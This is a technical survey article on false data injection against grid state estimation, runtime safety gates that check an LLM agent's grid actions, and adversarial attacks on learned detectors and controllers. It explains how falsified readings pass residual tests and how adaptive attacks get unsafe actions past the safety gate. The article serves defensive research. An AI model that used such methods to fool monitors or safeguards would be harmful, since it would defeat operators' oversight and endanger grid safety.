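No meter measures the whole condition of a grid, and every meter is slightly wrong. Control centres therefore use state estimation, which computes the most likely condition of the grid from many measurements. The software looks for the voltages and flows that best fit all the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. This works because physical laws relate the readings to each other. For example, the power entering a junction must equal the power leaving it.

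Suppose a substation supplies two lines that carry 60 and 40 MW. Each line has a meter, and a third meter measures the total. The meters are typically wrong by about 1 MW, and they read 62, 41 and 100 MW. These readings cannot all be correct, because the two line readings add up to 103 MW. If the three meters are equally accurate, the estimator spreads the discrepancy evenly and estimates 61, 40 and 101 MW, which do add up.

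A residual is the difference between a reading and its estimate. Here the residuals are 1, 1 and −1 MW. Bad-data detection applies statistical tests to the residuals to flag measurements inconsistent with the estimated state. The usual test divides each residual by the meter's typical error, squares the results and adds them up. For these three meters, ordinary errors would push the sum above 6.6 only 1 per cent of the time. The sum is 3, so the readings pass.

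If the first meter then fails and reads 83, the estimates become 75, 33 and 108 MW. Every residual grows to 8 MW, positive or negative, and the sum of the squares rises to 192. The test raises an alarm, but with so few meters it cannot identify the faulty one.

### Errors that fit the grid model

The test works only if bad readings contradict the others. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker can falsify measurements to shift the estimated state without creating a contradiction. The paper named this technique false data injection.

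In the example, suppose an attacker lowers both the first line's reading and the total by 20 MW. The meters now show 42, 41 and 80, and the estimates become 41, 40 and 81. The residuals are still 1, 1 and −1, so the test gives the same result. If the first line is rated at 70 MW, the operator sees 29 MW of spare capacity when there is really about 9 MW.

The same reasoning applies to a network of any size, at least in the simplified DC model. Let z be the readings, x̂ the estimated state, and H the grid model, which converts a state into the readings it should produce. The residuals are z − Hx̂. If the attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any shift in the state, the estimate moves to x̂ + c. The new residuals are

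(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

and are therefore unchanged. A stricter threshold would not help, because it would reject the honest readings just as often as the false ones.

In the extended version of the work, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated such attacks on standard test networks. On one with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control only 10 meters to set a single estimated value to a chosen number. They also proved that an undetectable attack always exists if the attacker controls more meters than the total number of meters minus the number of unknowns. The substation has three meters and two unknown flows, so controlling any two meters is enough.

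These attacks are difficult to carry out. Liu and colleagues point out that the attacker has to know the current layout of the network, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures, and has to tamper with meters that are often inside protected substations. Experienced control-room staff might also notice that something looks wrong, but they won't have that chance if an automatic gate approves actions without involving them.

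The original result covered only the DC model. Xiao and Weng (2026) show in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that false data can also pass the residual test in the full AC model, which includes voltage and reactive power. In their geometric description, all the sets of readings that a real grid could produce form a curved surface. The residual test measures how far the received readings are from that surface, so it cannot distinguish a false set of readings on the surface from a true one.

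Xiao and Weng also used past measurements and the general form of the power equations to produce false readings close to the surface, without knowing the details of the particular network. Keeping those details secret is therefore only a partial defence. They tested simulated networks of 14 to 200 nodes, but the geometric argument applies to any detector that only checks whether the readings are consistent with each other, including learned detectors.

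### When the agent and the gate share the same evidence

A gate like TwinGridShield starts its calculation from the estimated state. If an LLM agent used the same estimate to choose the action, the gate's approval adds little assurance. Xia uses the term "shared-evidence failure" for cases where the gate approves an action that breaks a limit because it and the AI relied on the same false data. This is a common-cause failure in which the shared component is information instead of a power supply or a cable.

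Robots can have the same problem as grids. Wang and colleagues warn that a robot's safety filter can repeat the planner's mistake if both use the same corrupted camera feed or map. They recommend that developers report which sensors each safeguard depends on.

If the gate and the agent receive the same false input, they will reach the same wrong answer, even if their software was written separately and works perfectly.

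Consider a street with many solar panels. Exporting more solar power raises the local voltage, so the grid operator sometimes limits exports and releases the limit when there is room. Engineers express voltage relative to its nominal value, and in this example it must stay at or below 1.050, or 5 per cent above nominal. The estimated voltage is 1.040. An agent proposes to let the panels export more, and the twin predicts that this will raise the voltage by 0.008:

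1.040 + 0.008 = 1.048

The gate approves the action. The agent would have made the same calculation and reached the same answer.

Now suppose someone has falsified the data from the solar equipment, and the true voltage is higher than the estimate. A smart meter on the street, which reports through a separate network, reads 1.046. The gate repeats the calculation from that reading:

1.046 + 0.008 = 1.054

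The voltage would exceed the limit, so the gate rejects the action.

The second calculation works better than having the gate raise an alarm when the meter and the estimate disagree. The gap between them is only 0.006, about twice the typical error of the smart meters in Xia's study, so a test sensitive enough to detect it would give many false alarms. The second calculation checks whether the action is safe according to the independent meter, and 1.054 is over the limit whether or not the gap is large enough to trigger an alarm.

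Xia proves a bound for this check. If the smart meter reads at most 0.003 too low and the twin underestimates the rise by at most 0.001, an approved action cannot exceed the limit by more than 0.004 at that meter. Falsified solar data cannot change this bound as long as they do not affect the meter or the predicted rise. The bound applies only where the gate reads a meter.

### How the two kinds of gate performed

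Xia tested this idea on a simulated distribution grid, the local network that delivers power to customers, with 123 nodes and 26 solar installations. One simulation represented the real grid, and a separate twin represented what the operator believed about it. This separation avoids the main weakness of Rafy's first test, where the gate and the answer key used the same model.

The study covered 1,654 requests to release export limits, some with honest data and others with false data or mistakes in the operator's records. Xia chose requests that would bring the voltage close to the limit. The safe requests left it less than 1 per cent below the limit, and the unsafe ones pushed it slightly above. The results therefore cover difficult decisions rather than a typical day's requests.

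The attacker knew the operator's model and could falsify everything the solar equipment reported, but could not alter the smart meters or the utility's own measurements. An attacker this strong is plausible. Solar equipment often reports through its manufacturer's online service, and Xia cites a 2025 security study that found 46 vulnerabilities in the products of three large suppliers.

With untampered data, an ordinary gate with an AC twin and bad-data detection approved 3 per cent of unsafe requests and rejected 3 per cent of safe ones. When an attacker falsified the data, it approved 95 per cent of the unsafe requests. The attack typically raised the bad-data statistic by 0.9, but triggering an alarm would have taken a rise of about 30.

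The false data were hard to detect because distribution grids have few meters. At the substation described above, a third of any change to one reading appears in its residual. For the solar installations' reported power, the share was typically 1 per cent, because the estimator had almost no other measurements of the panels' output to check the reports against.

Xia's independent-evidence gate adds two checks. It first repeats the voltage calculation using readings from four smart meters. If all four results are within the limit, it applies a quarter or a half of the requested change and checks that the voltage responds as predicted. Under the same attack, this gate approved 3.1 per cent of unsafe requests (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 7.3 per cent). None of the approved requests exceeded the limit by more than 0.5 per cent.

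The trade-off was a false-rejection rate of 22 per cent. Most of the rejected safe requests were very close to the limit. Without the test action, the gate rejected 56 per cent of the safe requests that would have ended within 0.25 per cent of the limit, but only 1 per cent of those between 0.75 and 1 per cent below it. An operator could therefore use the extra checks only for requests close to the limit, but would have to judge the distance cautiously, because the attack also makes dangerous requests look further from the limit than they are.

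The gate treats a request the same way whether it comes from an LLM agent, which Xia tested separately, or from ordinary software.

### Why adding the meters to the estimator helped less

An engineer might ask why the gate needs a separate check when the operator could feed the four smart-meter readings into the state estimator. The estimator already combines data from many sources, and more measurements should improve its estimates.

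Giving the estimator the same readings as the direct check improved it, but not by much. Xia adjusted both methods to the same false-rejection rate on half of the cases and compared them on the other half. The direct check approved 8.4 per cent of unsafe requests, and the estimator with these readings approved 31.9 per cent.

The estimator balances all its measurements against each other. The false solar data had a stated accuracy similar to that of the four genuine readings, and few other measurements contradicted it, so the genuine readings typically moved the estimate only 16 per cent of the way back to the true value. On the solar street, this would raise the estimated voltage from 1.040 to about 1.041. Adding the predicted rise gives 1.049, so the gate would still approve the action. The direct check would reject it based on a single reading of 1.046.

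Adding more meters was an inefficient fix. With 16 meters, the estimator still approved 15 per cent of unsafe requests, about the same share as the direct check with one meter.

Giving the solar data much less weight in the estimator closed most of the gap and cut unsafe approvals to 10.4 per cent, but the operator has to know in advance which source might be false. The reweighted estimator also did better than the direct check when the attacker controlled only the installations making the request, because there were enough genuine readings to outweigh the false ones. The estimator is therefore still useful when a few readings are false, but the direct check matters most when a whole data source may be false.

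### Attacks designed for the new gate

Xia had designed the attack for the ordinary gate, so the 3.1 per cent figure is weak evidence of what an attacker who knew about the smart meters could do. He therefore ran an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the safeguard being tested.

This attack exposed a serious flaw in the gate. The gate no longer took the present voltage from the solar data, but its twin still used that data to predict the voltage rise. An attacker who misreported how much power the panels were already producing could make the predicted rise too small. If the twin on the solar street predicted a rise of 0.003 instead of 0.008, the result would be 1.049 even with a correct meter reading, and the request would pass. In this test, the independent-evidence gate approved 87 per cent of unsafe requests, and the estimator with the added readings approved 98 per cent.

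The remedy was to predict the rise from the export limits the operator had set, which the attacker could not change. This had almost no effect on predictions from data that had not been falsified. With the fix in place, attacks designed for each gate got 20 per cent of unsafe requests past the independent-evidence gate, 36 per cent past the estimator that treated solar data as unreliable, and 78 per cent past the estimator with the same meter readings.

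For an operator who expects a capable attacker, 20 per cent is a more realistic figure than 3.1 per cent. Most of the unsafe requests that the gate approved would have exceeded the limit only slightly. The gate approved 1.7 per cent of requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5 per cent.

The true risk could still be higher, because the attacker chose from only 18 candidate attacks for each request. The fix also worked less well than Xia had predicted. He expected at least 90 per cent of the remaining attacks to change the predicted rise by no more than 0.2 per cent of nominal voltage, but only 71 per cent stayed within that limit.

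A safeguard can have an independent sensor and still depend on the suspect data through another part of its calculation. To find such dependencies, the operator has to trace every input to the gate's decision, including the inputs to the twin, back to its source.

### Why honest mistakes in the records remained difficult

The gate also relies on records of which equipment connects where. In distribution grids, these records are often wrong even when no attacker has altered them. The most dangerous mistake in Xia's tests involved phases, the three separate wires that deliver power in most grids, each with its own voltage. If the records put a solar installation on the wrong phase, the twin predicts the voltage rise on that wire and misses it on the wire where it will happen.

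When a phase label was wrong, the ordinary gate approved 42 per cent of unsafe requests. The independent-evidence gate approved 12 per cent, a much smaller improvement than it made against false solar data. The smart meters were not fully independent here, because the operator uses the same records to work out which phase each meter is on. A mistake in those records could therefore affect both the prediction and the measurement meant to check it.

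The test action helped but was often too small. When the gate applied only a quarter of the change, the difference between the expected and actual response was typically less than twice the measurement noise. A larger test would have made the difference clearer but would also have been more likely to exceed the limit.

Other mistakes followed a similar pattern. When the records greatly understated the resistance and reactance of a side branch, unsafe approvals fell from 24 per cent with the ordinary gate to 10 per cent with the new one.

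Bad-data detection caught the largest errors, such as a switch recorded as closed when it was open. In those cases, no gate that used the detection approved an unsafe request, but the ordinary gate also rejected every safe request and would keep doing so until someone corrected the records.

### How many false sensors can a check tolerate?

Xia's gate depends on smart meters that the attacker cannot reach. An operator may not know which sensors are safe, but may be able to assume that an attacker controls only a few. Suppose three meters measure the same voltage as 1.040, 1.046 and 1.046, and at most one reading is false. If 1.040 were correct, the other two would both be false, so the voltage must be 1.046, ignoring small measurement errors.

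If there are only two meters and they read 1.040 and 1.046, either could be the false one. More computing power or a better algorithm would not help, because the readings are the same whichever meter is false.

Four meters are not enough if two may be false, because they can split two against two. In general, if an attacker controls up to q meters of one quantity, the operator needs at least 2q + 1. With only 2q, the attacker can hide the true value by falsifying half of the meters, because the operator cannot tell which half is correct.

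Most systems have sensors that measure different quantities, and some can replace others. On the petrol tank, a pressure sensor at the bottom can replace a level gauge, because the pressure depends on the height of the liquid. A flow meter cannot, because it measures how fast the level is changing but not the starting level. Engineers therefore use a more general condition called 2q-sparse observability, which a system meets if the remaining sensors can still determine its complete state after any 2q sensors are removed.

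*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) gives this as the exact condition for recovering the state of a linear system when up to q sensors send false data. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) gives a simpler consequence, that recovery is impossible once the attacker controls at least half of the sensors.

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, applies the condition to a runtime assurance decision module that steps in only once the system has passed its switching threshold. He proves that, without measurement noise, such a module can guarantee safety against q false channels if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. The "only if" half also assumes that the untrusted controller can push the system into the states that the false readings hide.

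A module can remain safe even when the condition fails if it is allowed to intervene unnecessarily. With two meters, it can always act on the more dangerous reading, here 1.046, and reject the solar request. An attacker then can't cause a dangerous approval, but can stop the AI controller from operating by making one meter read 1.060, which blocks every request. This is acceptable only if the fallback can run the system for a long time, which is doubtful where the fallback is to do nothing.

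Al-Eryani tested this on a simulated mobile phone network of six cells, not on a power grid or an industrial plant. An AI controller shifts traffic between cells, and each cell has a maximum load. Some measurements come from customers' phones, which an attacker can own, and the base stations count others. One checking module accepted a single explanation of the readings, which the attacker had chosen. It never switched to the fallback, and the load reached about 53 times the limit. Another module considered every explanation consistent with the readings and kept the load to 58 per cent of the limit. A module using an ordinary least-squares estimate also switched in time, so this test does not show that current methods would fail against the attack.

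### How trusted sensors change the count

The 2q condition assumes that any sensor could be false. If the operator knows that a particular meter is sound, that meter's reading is enough. Suppose the solar street has ten meters and the attacker may control nine. The 2q condition would allow for only four false meters, but the operator can ignore those nine if it knows the tenth is trustworthy and accurate.

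The same thing happens in larger systems once the trusted sensors can determine the state on their own. In the simulated phone network, Al-Eryani found that two trusted counters were not enough to do this, and the decision module could tolerate one false channel. With three, it could tolerate false data from all six channels that relied on customers' phones. Without information about which sensors were trustworthy, it would have tolerated only two false sensors among the same nine.

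The number of trusted sensors needed and the best place to put them depend on the network. In one comparison, two neighbouring counters did better than two on opposite sides of the network. Al-Eryani warns against treating this as a general rule, since a different layout could reverse the result.

Engineers can also relax the condition by having the safeguard determine only whether the system is near a limit, rather than its full state. This is enough to prevent an overload. In Al-Eryani's network, checking only a limit on one cell's load raised the tolerable number of false channels from one to two, and checking only a limit on the total load raised it to three. On some other layouts this made no difference.

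The calculation can be sensitive to small errors in the model. When Al-Eryani estimated the network's behaviour from recorded data, an error of only 0.14 per cent in the model raised the apparent number of tolerable false channels from one to three. With that error, the sensors appeared just able to distinguish two states that were really indistinguishable. In practice noise would hide such a small difference, so engineers should require a clear margin before counting two states as distinguishable.

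The theory applies to plants and grids only as far as its assumptions hold there. It assumes that the system is linear and that the set of false channels stays fixed, but a real attacker might switch between sensors. Al-Eryani presents the mechanisms, not the particular numbers, as his result. The count must also include only channels that an attacker would need to compromise separately. Three solar inverters that report through one manufacturer's service may look like three sensors, but one intrusion can falsify the data from all of them.

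### Comparing the remedies

Xia tested several remedies on the same network. The attack on solar data in the table is the one designed for gates without independent meters, so an adaptive attacker would raise the low figures in the last two rows.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false solar data | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase label | Safe requests rejected, honest data |
|---|---|---|---|
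| Ordinary gate | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| With a margin of 0.5% | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| With a margin of 1% | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Direct check with fresh solar readings | 82% | 29% | 18% |
| Small test action only | 94% | 21% | 3% |
| Direct check with independent meters | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Independent meters and test action | 3% | 12% | 22% |

A wider margin protects well against an accidental error of known size, such as a wrong phase label that shifts the prediction slightly. It works poorly against an attacker, who can falsify the data a little more to allow for it. Even the margin that blocked every safe request let through 22 per cent of the unsafe ones. It blocked so many safe requests because Xia placed them all within 1 per cent of the limit. On a grid that usually operates further from its limits, it would block fewer.

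**Independent sensors** helped most against false data, but only when they really were independent. A second reading from the solar equipment barely helped, because the attacker falsified that too. A digital signature is similarly limited, because it can show which device sent a reading and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the reading is true.

Making the meters more accurate was more useful than adding more of them. Increasing the number of meters from one to 16 cut unsafe approvals from 19 to 0.2 per cent, but raised false rejections from 11 to 37 per cent, because each extra meter was another chance for an ordinary error to cross the limit. Reducing the meters' constant error from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent lowered both rates.

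The gate also has to choose which meters to read, and an attacker may try to influence that choice. When the gate read meters where the estimated voltage was highest, the attacker could make the estimate at the dangerous spot look ordinary, and unsafe approvals in the direct check rose from 3 to 15 per cent. Reading meters where the action would have the largest effect avoided this. *Real-time Assessment of Distribution Grid Security through Adaptive Smart Meter Measurements* (2026) notes that utilities can receive only some smart-meter readings in real time, so the choice matters in practice. The readings that Xia's gate requests take minutes to arrive, which is acceptable for releasing solar power but would have been too slow to help in the Spanish blackout.

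**Small test actions**, which carry out part of a proposed action, check whether the model predicts the action's effect correctly, but not whether its starting point is correct. On the solar street, half the action should raise the voltage by 0.004, and it will do so whether the voltage started at 1.040 or 1.046. The test therefore barely helped against false solar data, but it halved the unsafe approvals caused by a wrong phase label. A meter that always reads slightly high or low does not affect the test, because only the change in voltage matters. But the test itself acts on the grid, and with wrong phase labels it occasionally pushed the voltage over the limit. Many actions, such as opening a circuit breaker, also cannot be done partially.

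**Filters designed for uncertain state.** Most safety filters treat the estimated state as the true one. A more cautious filter allows only commands that are safe in every state consistent with the readings. Suppose the petrol tank's gauge reads 9 metres and the designer allows for an error of up to 0.3 metres. The filter then uses a level of 9.3 metres, which leaves 0.7 metres, and permits a rise of 0.07 metres a minute instead of 0.1. If the level is really 9.9 metres, the error is three times what the designer allowed for, and the permitted rise is seven times the safe rate of 0.01 metres a minute.

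*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) presents such a filter for systems in which a neural network estimates the state from camera images. In a flight simulator, an attacker made small changes to the images that a taxiing aircraft used to find its position. The aircraft left the runway without the filter but stayed on it with the filter, which took about 0.03 seconds per decision. The guarantee requires known limits on the size of the image changes and on the network's ordinary error. The amount of calculation also grows very quickly with the number of variables, so the current method could not cover a large grid.

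GUARDIAN assumes that an attacker can change every input slightly. Sparse observability applies to an attacker who can change only a few inputs, but by any amount. A filter that protects against one attack may fail against the other, so an operator needs to know which kind the supplier assumed.

Another option is to correct the measurements before the controller uses them. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) considers both this and the usual approach of filtering commands, for small drones that have to keep apart when satellite navigation is unreliable.

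No filter can fully make up for missing information. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a limit on what any filter can achieve when it receives only part of the state, and refers to an older rule in control theory that situations a supervisor cannot tell apart must not require conflicting decisions. Suppose the same readings could mean either that a line is overloaded and the operator must cut demand, or that the line is healthy and cutting demand would needlessly black out a district. Either decision could cause harm, so caution does not settle the choice. The operator needs another measurement or a response that is acceptable in both cases.

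## How do learned detectors and controllers respond to manipulated measurements?

Operators can also train a model on past measurements to spot false readings, forecast demand or set the controls. Such a model may catch falsified data that passes a residual test, because it can learn patterns the grid equations do not contain. But small, carefully chosen changes to its inputs can reverse its output. Much of the evidence is in preprints, and most of it comes from simulations and recorded data, so the percentages describe particular test set-ups rather than working plants.

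### How small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. Researchers usually limit the alteration. In the bounded-change threat model, the attacker may change every input value by up to a fixed amount. Engineers first normalise values in litres, volts and degrees to a common scale, such as 0 to 1 across each sensor's range.

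Suppose a fault detector on the petrol tank takes 100 normalised readings, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. It raises an alarm when the total, called the decision score, is above zero. Half of the weights are 0.2 and half are −0.2, so their absolute values add up to 20. During a real fault the score is 0.4. An attacker who wants to hide the fault lowers every reading with a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every reading with a negative weight by 0.02. The score falls by

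0.02 × 20 = 0.4

and reaches the decision boundary. A slightly larger change silences the alarm, although each reading has moved by only about 2 per cent of its range.

Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the score by 0.02 × 0.2 × √100 = 0.04, a tenth as much. Random testing would therefore probably miss this weakness.

Over a small range of inputs, a neural network behaves approximately like a weighted sum. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's internal values and can use them to calculate which direction to push each input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) pushes the inputs in a single step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each one. A black-box attacker does not know the internal values and has to learn from the model's outputs or practise on a substitute model.

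### Why a plant differs from a photograph

Much of the early research used photographs, in which an attacker can change any pixel independently. The doctoral dissertation *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026) argues that those results do not transfer directly to power grids. Grid data describe physical processes, so false readings have to obey electrical laws and communication rules to look real.

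Comparing related readings rules out some attacks. Suppose two of the detector's 100 readings come from flow meters at either end of the same short pipe, and their weights are 0.2 and −0.2. The strongest unconstrained attack moves the two readings apart, which a simple comparison would expose. If the attacker avoids detection by moving both readings in the same direction by the same amount, their effects on the detector's score cancel out.

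Attackers also usually control only some of the sensors. If an attacker controlled ten of the 100 readings, changing each by 0.02 would lower the score by only 0.04. To reach the boundary, the attacker would have to change each by 0.2, a fifth of its range, which is much easier to notice.

In a feedback loop, a false level reading makes the controller move the valve, which changes the real level and every later reading. The attacker therefore has to keep adjusting the false data to match the changing process. But errors too small to matter in one cycle can build up over many.

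### Detectors in industrial plants

Many studies of industrial detectors use recordings from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down research plant in Singapore. The recordings cover 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days that included attacks (*SRLR*, 2025).

Two results from 2020 set the pattern for later work, and *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises both. Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks on SWaT from a neural-network detector by falsifying an average of 2.87 of the 12 sensors it monitored. Erba and colleagues found that replaying old readings worked poorly when the attacker controlled fewer than 95 per cent of the monitored values, presumably because old readings from some sensors contradict live readings from the rest. They also altered a subset of readings while preserving the relationships between sensors. These attacks worked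 in real time on an industrial testbed, and black-box versions transferred between three types of neural network, so an attacker could prepare against a substitute model without seeing the plant's own.

Later studies have mostly reduced what the attacker needs. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack that changes the timing of network data but not their values, so the attacker doesn't have to falsify any sensor readings. *HKD-ACPA* (2026) assumes that the attacker has only local measurements and a record of the detector's past outputs, and never queries the detector. *Baiting AI* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to find attack strategies with less knowledge of the plant. It also notes that ConAML, an earlier method that kept false data consistent with linear physical laws, had been tested only in simulation.

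Attackers may also interfere before a detector enters service, by falsifying its training data. The detector may then learn to treat the falsified pattern as normal. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares eleven detectors trained on contaminated SWaT data.

False alarms can make a detector useless even when the detector itself isn't attacked. *SRLR* compares several detectors on a load-frequency control system, which adjusts generation to keep the grid's frequency steady. When the attacks came from a malicious controller, a neural detector called DAGMM caught all of them, but only 16 per cent of its alarms were correct. The best neural network in the comparison caught 99 per cent of attacks, and 99 per cent of its alarms were correct.

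Scores like these also depend on how common attacks are in the test data. Attacks make up about 12 per cent of the SWaT test data. If a detector caught 99 per cent of attacked readings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of normal ones, 93 per cent of its alarms on that data would be correct. In a plant where one reading in 10,000 is attacked, only about 1 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If it checked the readings once a second, it would raise more than 800 false alarms a day.

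### Forecasts and stability models

A false forecast matters when other software acts on it. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) studies attacks on the demand forecasts that a utility uses to decide how to reconnect customers after an outage. The attacker can query the forecasting model and change a few inputs, but knows nothing about the model's design. Such queries are plausible because some utilities run these models on cloud platforms, which an outsider might reach without entering the utility's own network. *Mind the Intention* (2026) lists other studies in which false demand or solar forecasts raised costs or made grid operation less secure.

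The size of a forecast error is a poor measure of the harm it causes. Suppose a factory runs in whichever of two hours has the lower forecast price, and the forecasts are 50 and 52 euros per megawatt-hour. Raising both forecasts by 20 euros creates a large error but does not change the schedule. Raising only the first by 3 euros moves production to the more expensive hour. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) therefore examines how attacks on price forecasts affect the factory's schedule. Forecast errors grew with attack strength, and the study treats 0.1 as the highest strength at which an attack could remain stealthy.

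Stability models have to work faster, because they estimate just after a fault whether voltages will recover or generators will stay in step. *QSTAformer* (2025) tests a voltage-stability model against attackers with full or partial knowledge of the model, who change voltage readings by 1, 3 or 5 per cent of nominal. It describes all three changes as within normal sensor error under the IEEE C37.118 standard, but the standard's basic limit in steady conditions is a total error of 1 per cent. An ordinary sensor could therefore mislead a model that fails at 1 per cent, while an error of 5 per cent would usually require a faulty sensor or an attacker. *AI-Enhanced Resilience in Power Systems* (2025) reports that few studies of these models have combined several kinds of attack, such as falsifying some data and blocking the rest.

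### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Chung and Zhang (2026) give the clearest figures on a learned controller in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*. They simulated a local grid with 123 nodes and 20 solar installations. The controller adjusted solar inverters, transformer settings, capacitors and batteries once an hour to keep every voltage within 5 per cent of nominal. A white-box attacker could change each voltage reading by up to 10 per cent of nominal. The table shows the number of voltage violations over 50 simulated days. Its last two rows are for controllers trained against attacks.

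| Training | No attack | FGSM attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| With FGSM attacks | Not reported | 0 | 257 |
| With PGD attacks | Not reported | 0 | 0 |

PGD raised violations more than eightfold for the ordinary controller. It did more damage than FGSM even though it changed only 44 per cent of the altered readings by the maximum amount, compared with 92 per cent for FGSM. An operator who looks only for large deviations might therefore miss the more harmful attack.

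Still, the permitted change was very large for a power grid. A true voltage of 1.00 could appear as 0.90 or 1.10, far outside the normal band of 0.95 to 1.05, and a basic alarm might catch it. The experiment shows how the controller responds to false readings that nothing else has checked. Even with unaltered data, the ordinary controller caused 650 violations.

Other researchers train agents to change how lines connect at substations, an area that has grown since the competition *Learning to Run a Power Network* began in 2019. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments on a 14-node grid, confirms that agents struggle in current adversarial settings and acknowledges a large gap between the test grids and real ones. In some of these tests the opponent disconnects lines rather than falsifying data, so a good result may show only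 that the agent can handle accurately reported outages.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) uses a second agent to disturb the inputs of a competition agent on a simulated 14-node grid. It maps which generation, demand and line-flow values are most vulnerable. An operator could use this map to decide which measurements to protect first, but would have to redo it after retraining the agent.

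### An emergency brake with false perception

Conventional safeguards can fail in the same way when they get their information from a learned model. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated cars that detect obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A neural network identified objects in the lidar data, and a simple rule applied the emergency brake when a collision was less than 1.2 seconds away. In the baseline runs, the car had no collisions in motorway driving, stop-and-go traffic, cut-ins or encounters with parked vehicles.

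The researchers then introduced errors into the list of objects. When the car ahead disappeared from the list for more than 0.4 seconds on a motorway, 27.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision. The braking system treated the reappearing car as a new object and started braking on average 0.6 seconds late, in which time a car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 18 metres. When they added a phantom obstacle instead, the system braked hard in 41.8 per cent of motorway runs.

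Simple changes to the braking logic helped. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7 per cent. This rule also delays the response to a real obstacle that appears suddenly, so the number of frames has to be a compromise. Slowing down whenever the detections became unstable cut motorway collisions from 27.3 to 9.4 per cent, but made journeys 6.8 per cent longer.

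Ganiuly and colleagues inserted the errors directly, without physically attacking a lidar. The results therefore show what the brake does after a perception failure, but not how often an attacker could cause one.

### Training against attacks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to respond correctly to the altered inputs. Mathematically, this means choosing the model's settings θ to minimise the average of

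max error(θ, x + δ), over all changes δ within the limit

where x is an honest input. The search for the worst δ is usually too hard to solve exactly, so developers use an attack such as PGD to find a bad one. The model then becomes robust to the kind of attack that the search finds. In Chung and Zhang's tests, training with FGSM removed every violation under FGSM but left 257 under the stronger PGD.

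Chung and Zhang trained the controller on normal operation for 1,000 simulated days and then added attacks half of the time, because strong attacks early in training can make learning unstable. The average score on unmanipulated data improved slightly, from −7.11 to −6.73 on a scale where zero would be perfect, although adversarial training often reduces performance on such data. The ordinary controller had learned slowly, so some of this improvement may reflect a weak baseline. The PGD-trained controller changed device settings 8.69 times an hour under FGSM and 6.24 times an hour under PGD, and frequent switching wears out equipment.

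The controller could have achieved no violations under such large false readings by relying less on all voltage readings and more on a routine that suits typical days. That routine would work in the tests, where demand stayed within 20 per cent of the recorded profiles, but it could fail in an emergency with an unusual voltage. To rule this out, a developer would need to test the controller with accurate readings of rare, dangerous conditions.

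For forecasting, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) add in *Detect, Repair and Audit* that adversarial training takes a lot of computation for large models and can overfit to known attacks. They also discuss randomised smoothing, which averages a model's outputs over many noisy copies of an input. This can provide a mathematical guarantee, but only against the kind of change the guarantee assumes, which may not match an attack spread over time.

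### Physical checks and groups of detectors

A physics-based consistency check compares readings with a known physical law, so it does not depend on what a model has learned. In the petrol tank, a net inflow of 600 cubic metres an hour should raise the level by 1.2 metres an hour. If the gauge shows no change, either the gauge or the flow measurement is wrong.

The check has to tolerate normal sensor errors, and an attacker can keep false readings within that tolerance. If the operator allows for a 5 per cent error in the flow, the gauge can understate the rise by 6 centimetres an hour without triggering an alarm. After five hours of filling, it reads 30 centimetres too low. The high-level alarm, set 60 centimetres below the rim, would sound 15 minutes late and leave the operator only 15 minutes to respond. A separate level switch at a fixed height would limit this error, because the switch's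 error does not grow with time.

An ensemble combines several models in the hope that an attack on one will not fool the others. This works better if each model depends on different evidence. Erba and colleagues' attacks transferred between different types of neural network, so even detectors of different types may share a weakness if they are trained on the same readings.

Shi and colleagues built a system to detect manipulated meter readings in electricity-demand forecasting. Six small models examine different features, such as the time, the shape of the readings and the consistency of the forecast, and another model combines their results. If the system rejects an input, it repairs the readings using the same customer's data from an earlier period without manipulation. The study assumes that the attacker can falsify readings from some meters and query the forecasting model, and knows how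 the defence works but not its exact settings.

In the best configuration, the F1 score exceeded 0.91 on three datasets with two types of attack. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If the two shares were equal, a score of 0.91 would mean that the defence missed 9 per cent of attacks and that 9 per cent of its alarms were false. Repair removed up to 83 per cent of the error the attack added to the readings. Both attack methods predate this defence, so these scores do not show how well it would withstand an adaptive attack.

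Detection and repair took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.5 milliseconds at worst. Shi and colleagues compare this with a 16-millisecond limit in the IEEE 1646 standard, but that limit also has to cover sending the message, which would leave only 1.5 milliseconds for sending in the worst case.

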